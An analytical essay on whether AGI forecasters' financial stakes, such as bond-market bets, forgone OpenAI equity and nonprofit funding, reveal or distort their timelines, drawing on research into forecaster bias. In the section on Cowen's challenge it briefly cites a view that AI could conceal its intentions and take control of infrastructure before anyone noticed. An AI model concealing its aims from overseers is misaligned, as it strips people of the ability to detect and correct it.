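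AGI is not the obvious explanation for the rise in interest rates. American inflation was 3.8% in October, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its policy rate in December. The ten-year real rate reached its market record of 4.41% in January 2000, when hardly anyone expected AGI. However, Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that the rise in ten-year rates between late February and September was mostly in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't account for much of it.

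The table shows what rates would be if investors thought AGI was possible but not certain, which helps show what rates of this size could rule out. It assumes that growth stays at 2% without AGI. With AGI, growth stays at 2% for two years and then jumps to 10% for the remaining eight years of a ten-year bond. As before, ρ is 1% and σ is 1.

| Chance investors give to AGI within two years | Ten-year real rate |
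|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 9.4% |

The rate rises slowly at first because the bond's price depends most on the futures where investors stay relatively poor and value the bond most. In this model, investors who gave AGI a 50% chance by late 2028, roughly Kokotajlo's original median, should want a rate of almost 6%, about twice what they were getting. But raising the chance from 0% to 20% adds only one percentage point. Rates rose that much in the year to November 2026, and a central bank fighting inflation can easily cause a rise of that size. Nobody knows to within a point what the rate would be without AI. So real rates are decent evidence that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth within a few years, but poor evidence about whether they give it a one-in-five chance.

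### Why the bond market might be wrong, or unreadable

Investors as a group could be mistaken. A price reflects what a few people know only if they trade enough to move it, and those who expect AGI soon control very little of a market worth tens of trillions of dollars. They also have better investments available. Someone who bets against a ten-year bond makes roughly 9% before costs if the rate rises by one percentage point, whereas shares in SK Hynix rose sixteenfold. Someone who bet against the bond in late 2022 would have waited nearly four years for the rate to rise about 1.2 points, while paying to keep the position open.

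Investment returns, like winnings from a bet on AGI, may be worthless when they arrive. Someone who expects AGI soon could instead borrow money and spend it now, but most people can't borrow much at the rate the government pays.

The other doubts are about the theory itself. An early objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), was that "economic growth" can mean getting ten times more of today's goods or getting goods that don't exist yet, such as a cure for ageing, and that these are different. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps producing new things that people badly want, people might save as much as ever and rates might not rise, although the risk of extinction would still push rates up. They also accept that uncertainty can lower rates, because people who think AI will either make them rich or take their job may save more in case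 they lose it.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has a model in which AGI lowers the interest rate on safe assets. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), that rate falls to almost zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for owning shares, rises from 6% to over 20%. In models of this kind, AI's gains go mostly to people who own risky assets, and people who don't own them buy safe bonds because they expect to fall behind.

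If investors reasoned as Chow and colleagues say they should, impressive new models would have raised long-term interest rates, but the best direct evidence is that rates fell. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American bond yields around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, moved their dates for AGI closer.

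Thirty events is a small sample, and plenty of other news moved bond prices in those years. Andrews and Farboodi tried dropping up to three releases at a time and controlling for economic surprises, and rates still fell. In the simplest model, the average release made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or think extreme outcomes slightly less likely. But rates may also have fallen because AI's gains went to rich people who save a lot, or because good news about AI made the government's debt look safer. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is right.

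Investors seem to react to AI progress even when pricing bonds with no direct connection to it. But economists disagree about whether good news about AGI should raise or lower interest rates, so a rate of 2.8% doesn't show that anyone's timeline is wrong. AI share prices don't help much either. In a 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi noted that investors could expect AI companies to be very profitable without expecting lasting effects on growth.

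### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, thinks that people who expect AI to cause a disaster should trade on it, and that few do. In a 2026 post there, *Mistakes in financial economics*, he suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that would pay out in a crash and investing the rest of one's savings as usual. He suspects that people who won't do this don't, deep down, think the outcome will be so bad.

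He argues that only bets against something show what a person believes, because someone can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on AI shares. A long position in Nvidia, for example, pays off in many different futures, so it doesn't show which one its owner expects.

Tom Chivers, a science writer whom Cowen quotes, replied that AI would most likely make the economy boom, so betting against the market would be a terrible idea, and that the bet would be pointless if AI killed everyone. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios include an earlier, frightening but survivable stage when the options would pay off.

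Others told him that there would be no such stage, because AI systems would control the infrastructure before anyone began to worry. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen called it absurd to foresee a takeover but assume that nobody else will notice as the evidence accumulates. He has a point, but some people think AI could conceal its intentions until it was too late. The blog Strange Loop Canon concedes that these people have no way to bet on their belief, but complains that it is unfalsifiable.

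Cowen also answered an objection he attributes to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, that people might not know which shares to bet against. He said that if the danger is confined to a few companies, it isn't very systemic.

Yglesias (2026) gives the most convincing reply in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. People worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, which was to buy Nvidia or options that pay if the whole market rises sharply. They think AI will be extremely powerful and might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. He says their opposite in market terms is someone who thinks AI is a bubble.

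Whether they should also buy Cowen's puts depends on how likely they think a market crash is that leaves them time to cash in. If an option costs $1 and pays $25 when the market halves within a year, a buyer should expect to profit on average only if he puts the chance of that above 4%. A person might give AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and extinction a 10% chance, yet think that a crash with enough warning to cash in has only a 2% chance in any year. By his estimate, spending $10,000 a year on the options would lose him an average of $5,000 a year. He might still buy some as insurance, but if he doesn't, that is no reason to doubt that he believes his timeline.

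Aschenbrenner's bets against software and outsourcing companies were his most revealing positions by Cowen's standard, because they would probably have done badly if AI had turned out to be only moderately useful. His puts on chip companies are harder to interpret because they partly protected shares he already owned. He has since stopped shorting, but he closed those positions while his lenders were demanding money, so closing them isn't evidence that he changed his mind about AI.

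## What did Kokotajlo give up, and what does his nonprofit depend on?

Kokotajlo's nonprofit has no share price or investment returns to check, so the best evidence of his sincerity is his refusal to promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in April 2024. He believed that refusing would cost him about $2 million in equity, but OpenAI changed its policy in May and he kept it. His refusal is good evidence that he wanted to speak freely and didn't trust the company, but weak evidence of when he expected AGI. His nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, depends mainly on donations from one fund and one large donor, and would probably struggle if they decided that AGI was decades away.

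### The agreement he wouldn't sign

OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity units that vested over time, meaning that employees gradually earned the right to keep them. People who quit a company normally lose whatever hasn't vested and keep the rest. But under the exit agreement OpenAI used in 2024, departing employees could keep their vested units only if they signed within sixty days, and signing meant promising not to disparage the company. OpenAI could also bar former employees from the events where they could sell their units.

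TIME's short profile *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put the equity he risked at approximately $2 million, though he wasn't sure how to value it. On the forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that AI safety funders might repay some of what he had lost. When another user asked how much he had passed up, Kokotajlo answered that the equity "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". Asked to clarify, he confirmed that the family had given up $85 of every $100 it would have had. If $2 million was 85% of the total, the family had about $350,000 left.

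Vox reported the exit terms in mid-May. According to Getahun, Altman responded on X that the company had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it. He also promised that nobody would lose vested equity for refusing to sign. Later that month, Kokotajlo confirmed that he had kept his equity.

So he kept both the equity and the freedom to criticise OpenAI, although he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations from when he joined. He gave up his salary and presumably any unvested units, as anyone who resigns would. If he hasn't sold his vested units, they are probably worth far more now, and he has a financial interest in the company he criticises.

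### What the refusal is evidence of

OpenAI's later change of policy doesn't make Kokotajlo's refusal any less informative, because he decided based on what he expected to happen at the time.

If Kokotajlo had thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would back down, his expected loss would have been $1 million, and if he had been sure it would, he would have risked nothing. But he wrote on LessWrong about "the equity I gave up" before Altman's promise, which suggests he thought it was gone. Refusing to sign was much cheaper for people who left OpenAI after May 2024, so an outsider should infer much less from it.

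Repaying people like Kokotajlo, as simeon_c suggested, would have a similar effect. More employees might refuse to sign if they expected funders to cover their losses, and that could justify the expense, but each refusal would be weaker evidence of the employee's conviction.

Kokotajlo said he mainly wanted to be able to criticise the company in future. He didn't yet know what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention", so he doesn't seem to have expected to profit from the publicity. In June 2024 he signed an open letter with other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to TIME, they argued that AI laboratories have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked for protection for employees who warn the public.

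None of this required a particular AGI timeline. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 but thought OpenAI was dishonest would also have had reason to refuse, while someone who expected it in 2027 and trusted the company could have signed without objection. Suppose half of departing employees expect AGI soon, half distrust the company, and these views are unrelated. The table gives made-up probabilities that each kind of employee refuses to sign.

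| | Distrusts OpenAI | Trusts OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AGI soon | 20% | 1% |
| Expects AGI late | 15% | 1% |

With these numbers, employees who distrust OpenAI are 17.5 times as likely to refuse as those who trust it, while employees who expect AGI soon are only 1.3 times as likely to refuse as those who don't. If an outsider starts at 50% on both questions, a refusal should therefore raise his confidence that the employee distrusts OpenAI to about 95%, but his confidence that the employee expects AGI soon to only 57%.

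Distrust and short timelines are probably somewhat correlated, which would make the refusal slightly better evidence of a short timeline. This hardly matters in Kokotajlo's case, since few people doubted that he had one.

It isn't clear whether a short AGI timeline makes giving up OpenAI equity a bigger or smaller sacrifice. Suppose an employee's units are worth $2 million today and he expects them to be worth ten times as much if OpenAI builds AGI, and the same as now if it doesn't. If he thinks OpenAI has a 50% chance of building AGI, he would expect to give up $11 million on average, compared with $3.8 million if he thinks the chance is 10%. By this measure, a shorter timeline makes the sacrifice bigger. But if he also thinks that AGI will kill everyone or make money pointless, the units could be worth very little to him.

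### Jacob Coxon's two sets of shares

In September 2026 another researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit Anthropic and announced it on X, writing that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had given up his equity to leave, but two months later other outlets reported that he was keeping it, and then that he would donate it.

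These reports are about shares in two different companies. Coxon worked at OpenAI for three years before he joined Anthropic, and he kept his OpenAI equity. He got no Anthropic stock because he left after four months, and employees have to stay for six before any of it vests.

At Stanford on 9 November, a professor asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his OpenAI stake. "I like money, bro," he answered, and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He hasn't disclosed the size of the stake. After people ridiculed him online, he pledged to donate its full value to AI safety organisations but didn't name them, AFP reported in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

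| Equity | What he had to do to keep it | What he did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's in OpenAI | Sign a promise not to disparage the company | Refused | Kept it, because OpenAI changed its policy |
| Coxon's in Anthropic | Stay two more months | Resigned | Lost it |
| Coxon's in OpenAI | Nothing | Kept it, then pledged to donate its value | Pledged |

The timing of Coxon's resignation may be better evidence of a short AGI timeline than Kokotajlo's refusal. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 could have waited two months, collected some shares and resigned with the same message. By then Anthropic was about to go public at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Coxon told AFP that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027, and that he would like to do safety research but didn't think there was enough time.

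He may also have had a reason to leave without the shares. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which he couldn't have said in November, when he held Anthropic stock. It is also easier to give up one company's shares if you own another's, but Kokotajlo thought he was losing most of what his family had.

The pledge is weaker evidence than the resignation, though it will be stronger once a charity has the money. At Stanford, Coxon said he would donate the shares if he thought it "would change anything", and he made the pledge within days of being mocked, so embarrassment may explain it better than a change of view. The donation may also take a while. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 but did not hold another until November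 2025, about 18 months late, and then gave current and former staff little time to decide. Coxon might have to wait for the next round, or sell the shares and donate the cash.

He also said at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more impact doing safety research inside the company, and he didn't rule out going back. His doubt was about how to help, not about the danger. Two people with identical timelines could reasonably disagree about whether to quit.

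### What the AI Futures Project does

The AI Futures Project has seven staff. Kokotajlo is the executive director, Lifland and Larsen lead the research, Dean and Brendan Halstead are researchers, and two people run operations and communications. Besides *AI 2027*, the group has published a forecasting model and *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that sets out what the group thinks governments should do. Larsen is its lead author. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and deliberately leave each side able to destroy the other's computing power.

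The group also runs tabletop exercises, a kind of war game. Eight to fourteen people spend about four hours playing roles such as the American president, China or the chief executive of a leading AI company, and each tries to do what that person or government would do. In a fundraising page on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported that it had run about 35 of these exercises and that demand was spreading by word of mouth. Two people told the group that an exercise had led them to change careers.

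An exercise like this can show officials problems they hadn't considered, such as how little time they might have to react, but it can't test the timeline because the designers decide how fast AI improves. The group based the exercises on *AI 2027*, so participants who leave feeling that AGI is close have mostly learned what the designers already believed.

### Who pays for it

In 2025 the group sought $1.9 million to keep running until the end of 2026 if it made no new job offers, or $4.7 million if it made five. That September it announced $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to organisations working on risks to humanity's long-term future, and $3.05 million from private donors. The total of $4.49 million was close to the higher target. The fund also offered to match the next $500,000 in donations, so the group could raise up to another $1 million.

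Private donors therefore supplied about two-thirds of the announced money. The fund's grant alone wouldn't have covered even the lowest budget. On its website, the AI Futures Project lists the fund and "a major individual donor" as its main sources of income, alongside smaller donations and grants. It doesn't name the donor, who may have given much of the $3.05 million. If so, losing that donor could force the group to shrink.

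The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Forecasts of short timelines could benefit a donor with AI shares, since investors who expect AGI soon will probably pay more for them. But the nonprofit also wants governments to hold back superintelligence until 2040 and let dozens of competitors catch up, which would take away much of the leading companies' advantage and probably lower their share prices. Funding *AI 2040* would therefore be a poor way to protect an investment in Anthropic.

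Donors don't need to share Kokotajlo's timeline either. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gave the group a token donation through Manifund, wrote that *AI 2027* was "substantially faster than I predict" but "scarily plausible". A donor who gives AGI by 2030 only a 10% chance might still think too few people are preparing for it. Other donors do seem to share the group's urgency. One small donor wrote on its Every.org fundraising page that general superintelligence "is coming sooner than you think!"

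Nanda gave several reasons for expecting the group to attract public attention, including Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower "who tried to walk away from large amounts of money". That description is accurate, so the refusal has since helped the organisation. In the entry-threshold model, such a benefit reduces the net cost of a sacrifice only if the person expected it when he acted. Kokotajlo was nervous about the press in 2024 and hadn't yet founded the nonprofit, so he probably wasn't thinking about future donors.

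### The charge of profiting from alarm

A sceptic could argue that the group has a financial reason to publish frightening dates. *AI 2027* drew about a million visitors to its website and led to podcast appearances and a New York Times article, and the $4.49 million followed within six months. A scenario set in 2055 probably wouldn't have done as well. On its Every.org page, the AI Futures Project tells potential donors that AGI and superintelligence might arrive "within just a few years" and that the world isn't ready. Coxon seems to have expected a similar accusation when he resigned, because he added that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

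The usual reply is that anyone who wanted money would have stayed at a laboratory, and the numbers support this. If the group spent all $4.49 million on seven salaries over the sixteen months to the end of 2026, the average would be about $480,000 a year. Some of the money presumably goes on offices, travel and events, so unless the group has a lot of other income, typical pay must be well below that. At OpenAI, Kokotajlo built up about $2 million of equity in roughly two years, on top of his salary. A charity has no shares, so if *AI 2027* turns out to be right, he won't make a fortune from his organisation as Sutskever or Aschenbrenner might from theirs.

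This is a convincing answer to the claim that he invented his forecast to get rich. He also held it for more than two years before *AI 2027* brought in any of these donations. The claim that the organisation benefits from alarm is harder to answer, because people want things other than money. Kokotajlo has become famous, TIME put him on its list of influential people in AI, and members of Congress might be willing to talk to him. Many people would accept a large pay cut for that kind of fame and access, including people who sincerely believe what they publish.

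Pressure to attract attention can also come from well-meaning supporters. Austin Chen, who approved the proposal for Manifund and made a small personal donation, thought the core team already had plenty of researchers. He suggested that it consider hiring people who could produce content for a wide audience. That is sensible advice for an organisation that wants to influence the public, but following it would increase the share of staff whose success depends on how many people read the forecasts.

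In 2025 the group considered writing another ending for *AI 2027* with a longer timeline, to show readers that it wasn't confident in AGI by 2027 or soon after. A group that cared only about raising alarm would have had no reason to suggest this. But it gave the idea only a 25% to 50% chance of becoming a priority in the second half of the year, and gave policy recommendations and more tabletop exercises a 50% to 75% chance. The recommendations may well have been more useful, but the ranking left the faster scenario as the one most people had read.

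### If AGI seemed decades away

A delay of a few years in AGI's arrival wouldn't threaten the group much. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved into the 2030s by November 2025, and the organisation went on to publish another major scenario. An official preparing for AGI in 2032 could want the same tabletop exercise as one preparing for 2028.

A consensus that AGI won't arrive before 2060 would be much worse for the nonprofit. Few senior officials would spend four hours rehearsing a crisis that might come long after they left office, and detailed policy recommendations would be out of date long before anyone needed them. The group could still study chip production or forecast the effects of weaker AI systems, and Lifland, who ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, could forecast many other subjects. But it would have to persuade donors to fund what would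 in effect be a different organisation. The nonprofit couldn't respond to a long delay by selling products, as Safe Superintelligence could, or by buying shares in other industries, as Aschenbrenner could.

The one exception would be if governments adopted something like *AI 2040* and superintelligence arrived in 2040 as planned. It would then be late because the group had succeeded, and the group's forecasts of what would happen without such an agreement could still have been right. The group would also have plenty to do in the meantime.

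Closing the organisation might not cost Kokotajlo much money, since he could find another job and may still own his OpenAI equity. He would lose his platform and probably a good part of his reputation as a forecaster, which may matter more to him than a salary because he has spent years warning about AGI.

A loss of confidence in AGI could hurt the nonprofit even more if its donors' wealth is tied to AI companies. The Next Web points out that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has relied overwhelmingly on a Facebook fortune, but that the next tier of money comes from equity in OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon's pledge is a small example. If the AI Futures Project comes to depend on donors who hold such equity, its income will rise and fall with AI share prices. If people then came to believe that AGI was decades away, these donors would have less money to give as well as less reason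 to support the project.

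## How can a stake change what a forecaster believes and says?

A founder whose investors like short timelines might tell them that AGI will arrive in 2028 while privately expecting it in 2032. Or he might start out expecting 2032 and, after a year of pitching to investors, come to expect 2028. A bet or a confidential survey might reveal the first founder's real forecast, but the second would pass any test of sincerity. Economists and psychologists have studied both effects, mostly in economic forecasters, share analysts, students and gamblers. There is fairly good evidence that rewards change what forecasters say. The evidence that rewards change what they believe is more mixed, though some of it comes from better experiments.

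### Why a forecaster might exaggerate

Professional economists publish quite different forecasts, although they look at the same data and talk to each other constantly. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, proposed that some of them make their forecasts different to gain publicity. In their model, employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they attract. Only forecasters who turn out to be right get publicity, and they share it if several are right.

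Suppose ten forecasters agree that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, a 50% chance in 2028 and a 30% chance in 2029. Those who name the right year will equally split publicity worth $100,000. If all ten say 2028, each has a 50% chance of a $10,000 share, worth $5,000 on average. Someone who switched to 2029 would have a 30% chance of the whole $100,000, worth $30,000 on average. Others would switch too, until five say 2028, three say 2029 and two say 2027. Each can then expect $10,000, and nobody gains by switching.

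Now suppose employers also fine forecasters $5,000 for being one year off and $20,000 for being two years off. Some forecasters go back to forecasting 2028.

| Year | Chance, as all ten see it | Forecasters naming it if only publicity counts | If publicity and accuracy count | If only accuracy counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2028 | 50% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 2029 | 30% | 3 | 2 | 0 |

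When only publicity counts, the two people who say 2027 think there is an 80% chance they are wrong. A journalist who interviewed all ten forecasters would report a disagreement, though they don't disagree about anything. Any one forecast could be misleading, but the average is still a sensible estimate because exaggerations in the two directions roughly cancel out.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on twenty years of American growth forecasts from a newsletter that honours its most accurate contributor each year. Economists at industrial corporations, who forecast mainly for internal planning, differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points on average, compared with 0.82 points for independent forecasters, who have their own names to promote. The consensus was more accurate over the whole period than 37 of the 38 firms that contributed regularly.

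Overconfidence could explain this too. Two other economists, Ehrbeck and Waldmann, thought forecasters put too little weight on the consensus because they overrate their own judgement. In their interest-rate data, a forecaster who moved 0.10 percentage points away from last month's consensus added between 0.056 and 0.079 points to his error, in the same direction. A reader should therefore have ignored more than half of his departure from the consensus, whatever caused it. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasters revise their forecasts too much, as do people who don't call themselves professionals. These non-professionals presumably have less to gain from publicity, so strategy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

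In this model a forecaster has to be right to get any attention, but people who forecast AGI get attention years before anyone can check their forecasts. Laster and colleagues also discuss what they call the Rolodex hypothesis, after the card file where journalists used to keep phone numbers. Journalists want to hear from both extremes, so they keep calling someone who is always gloomy or always cheerful, whether or not he turns out to be right. This hypothesis probably fits AGI forecasting better than the contest model does. Under it, an extreme forecaster would benefit from staying extreme, at least until his date passed.

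### Why a forecaster might stay with the crowd

A forecaster who wants people to think he is well informed will shade his forecast towards what everyone already expected, if listeners assume that he is honest. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) contrasts this with winner-take-all contests, where forecasters exaggerate their differences.

Suppose most experts give AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and a young researcher finds private evidence that it will arrive by then. Suppose also that half of researchers are skilled and their private evidence is right 90% of the time, while for the other half it is no better than a coin toss. He doesn't know which half he is in, so he should treat his evidence as 70% reliable. That raises his estimate from 20% to 37%, so he still thinks AGI by 2030 is less likely than not.

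In 2030 people will judge the forecaster by whether he was right. Those who assume he reported what his evidence showed will rate the chance that he is skilled at 64% if he was right and 17% if he was wrong. He can expect an average rating of 34% if he predicts AGI by 2030 and 47% if he predicts no AGI by then. So he predicts no AGI and keeps his evidence to himself. Listeners who understand his incentive won't be fooled, but they will learn less than he knows.

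If the experts had started at 50%, his evidence would have raised his estimate to 70%, and he would have done better to report it honestly. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found something similar in the laboratory experiment they describe in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. People who wanted a reputation for being well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, although the experiment also produced behaviour that the theory hadn't predicted.

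Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus, even when they were equally accurate. This gives inexperienced forecasters a reason to stay close to the consensus. A researcher in his first job presumably risks more by making an unusual forecast than someone as well known as Sutskever does.

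It isn't always obvious which group a forecaster is trying to agree with. A prediction of AGI by 2027 stood out among economists in 2024, but it may have been fairly ordinary among the people Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo worked with at OpenAI, so a forecast that looks brave to the public could still be a safe one to share with former colleagues.

### Share analysts with clients to please

When a company first sells shares to the public, it pays an investment bank, the underwriter, to organise the sale. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy, and an analyst who criticises a client could lose the bank its next deal. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They compared "buy" recommendations from the lead underwriter's analysts with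 those from analysts at other firms.

| | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Return in the month before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The returns are relative to companies of similar size. Investors seem to have trusted the underwriters' analysts a little less, though the gap in the three-day returns could be due to chance. They discounted the advice far too little, if at all. The underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had just fallen, which is when a client most needs help.

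For 12 of the 14 largest banks, the companies they recommended but hadn't underwritten did better than the ones they had, so the banks weren't simply bad at picking shares. Michaely and Womack also found no support for the idea that a bank would give better advice about its own clients because it had learned more about them during months of investigation.

It is harder to tell whether the analysts believed their own advice. They may have recommended shares they privately doubted, or grown attached to companies they had worked with. Companies may also have chosen banks whose analysts already liked them. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals to choose between deliberate favouritism and companies' choice of banks as the explanation, and 23 chose favouritism, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are some evidence of favouritism because they made their own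 industry look bad, but all 26 were guessing about other people's motives, and years of newspaper coverage of such conflicts may have influenced them.

Analysts who cover banks provide better evidence that some forecasts are deliberately shaded. *Career concerns of banking analysts* reports that their first forecast of the year is relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic for banks that might one day hire them, but not for banks that are unlikely to. An analyst who truly admired a bank would probably be optimistic all year. A low final forecast, however, is easy for the bank to beat, which makes its managers look good. The analysts who did this most were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

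Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, used the forecasts and job moves of about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000 to study what employers reward. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up to a more prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were often more optimistic than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up. Accuracy mattered less for analysts covering their own firm's clients, and less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s than before it.

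Financial stakes can bias a whole profession by affecting who gets hired or funded, even if they don't change what anyone believes or says. After Jonathan Cohen, an analyst who valued technology companies cautiously, left Merrill Lynch, the bank hired Henry Blodget, who was more willing to accept the companies' own projections. Blodget may have been sincere. Investors choose among AI founders in a similar way, and they probably give more money to those who expect great things soon. Funded founders could therefore be more optimistic than AI researchers in general.

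### People who come to believe their own side

Experimenters can rule out this kind of selection by assigning stakes at random. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which pairs of students negotiated over a traffic accident. One student played an injured motorcyclist and the other played the driver he was suing. Both read the same material from a real case, in which a judge had already set an award between nothing and $100,000. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the award, with a small bonus for a good guess. Pairs that failed to settle had to pay legal costs and accept the judge's award.

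When pairs learned their roles before reading the case, the motorcyclists guessed about $18,600 more than the drivers, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When pairs learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle.

These students reported what they believed, since their guesses were private and a biased guess could cost them the bonus. Both groups had the same facts and financial interests, but only one knew its side while reading. In a later review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. A founder who reads new AI papers while running an AI company is in much the same position as the students who learned their roles first.

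*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers and got results largely in line with the original. In earlier bargaining experiments, *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that pairs with more biased ideas of a fair outcome went through longer strikes. Training doesn't seem to remove the bias. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky) describes earlier research in which both lawyers and law students were prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements when they represented a client.

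Babcock and Loewenstein also reviewed a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to name school districts as comparable to its own when the comparison suited it, so the two sides' lists differed. This evidence is weaker than the experiments, because a union official answering a survey may say what helps the union. But AGI forecasters make a similar choice when they decide which trend to extend and how many years of it to use, and a sincere person could easily find the convenient choice more reasonable.

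Founders also spend a lot of time persuading other people. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied how this affects beliefs at two international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, so a debater's side doesn't depend on his opinions. The researchers paid debaters for correct answers to factual questions relevant to the motion, and also measured their attitudes and their confidence in their position. On all three measures, debaters already leaned towards their assigned side before the debate started.

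Preparing to argue for a side was apparently enough to shift the debaters' beliefs, even though they were experienced, knew their side was arbitrary, and wouldn't earn more if the motion were true. A founder chooses his side and prepares the same case for years. His beliefs might shift more than a debater's, or hardly at all because he was already convinced.

### More confident after the bet

In a study published in 1968, the psychologists Knox and Inkster asked 141 people placing two-dollar bets at a Canadian racetrack to rate their horse's chances on a seven-point scale. Some were about to bet and others had just bet. The median rating was about 3.5 before betting and 4.8 after, though nobody could have learned anything about the horses in the few seconds between.

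Knox and Inkster explained this with Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. People dislike having acted against their own doubts, so once they can't undo the action, they give up some of those doubts. However, the study compared different people before and after betting, and some of those about to bet may still have been deciding. In the 1970s another team found the same pattern at a Canadian fair, where people who had just bet on a game were more confident than people about to bet.

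The theory itself has found less support recently. In 2024 Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues published a replication of a standard dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories, with almost 4,900 participants. Some people wrote an essay against their own opinion after being reminded that they were free to refuse, while others wrote one without that freedom. The theory predicts that the first group will change their minds more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. The researchers found no clear difference. But people who wrote against their own opinion ended up closer to the view they had defended than people who wrote about something neutral did.

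Arguing for a position seems to make people believe it more, as it did with the debaters, but whether they freely chose to argue for it may not matter much. For founders, years of pitching are therefore a more likely source of bias than the decision to leave OpenAI.

Self-persuasion also makes it harder to use a major commitment as evidence. Suppose a researcher gives AGI by 2028 a 30% chance, starts a company because that is enough to make it worthwhile, and two years later says 60%. He may be sincere both times, and starting the company may be evidence of that. But if half of the increase came from repeating his own pitch, only the other half can reflect what he learned about AI. His forecasts from before he had a company don't have this particular problem.

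### Which way would each venture push?

A laboratory with no product needs a forecast that is close enough to attract investors but far enough away to explain why it has nothing to sell. Suppose its investors want their money back within ten years, and it has to raise more every two. If the founder says superintelligence is a year away and it doesn't arrive, he will have to explain why at the next round. If he says twenty years, investors may not fund the laboratory again. A forecast of four years avoids both problems, and he can repeat it at the next round. It is even safer to give no date, as Safe Superintelligence did.

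A founder with a new idea may also benefit if people think his approach will work soon and his rivals' won't. Investors have little reason to fund a small company if existing methods are about to produce superintelligence, because the largest companies will probably build it first. Years of making this pitch could lead the founder to believe it. He would then be more confident in his own research, but his forecast for the whole field could move in either direction, because he would also expect less from his rivals.

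A fund manager needs to disagree with other investors, at least when he buys. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if demand for AI soars and nothing if it doesn't. Other investors put the chance at 10%, so the share costs $10. A manager who thinks the chance is 30% expects to triple his money. If everyone agreed with him, the share would cost $30 and he would have no advantage. Investors also have little reason to pay high fees to someone who thinks what everyone else thinks. The forecasting contest similarly rewards people for being right when others are wrong.

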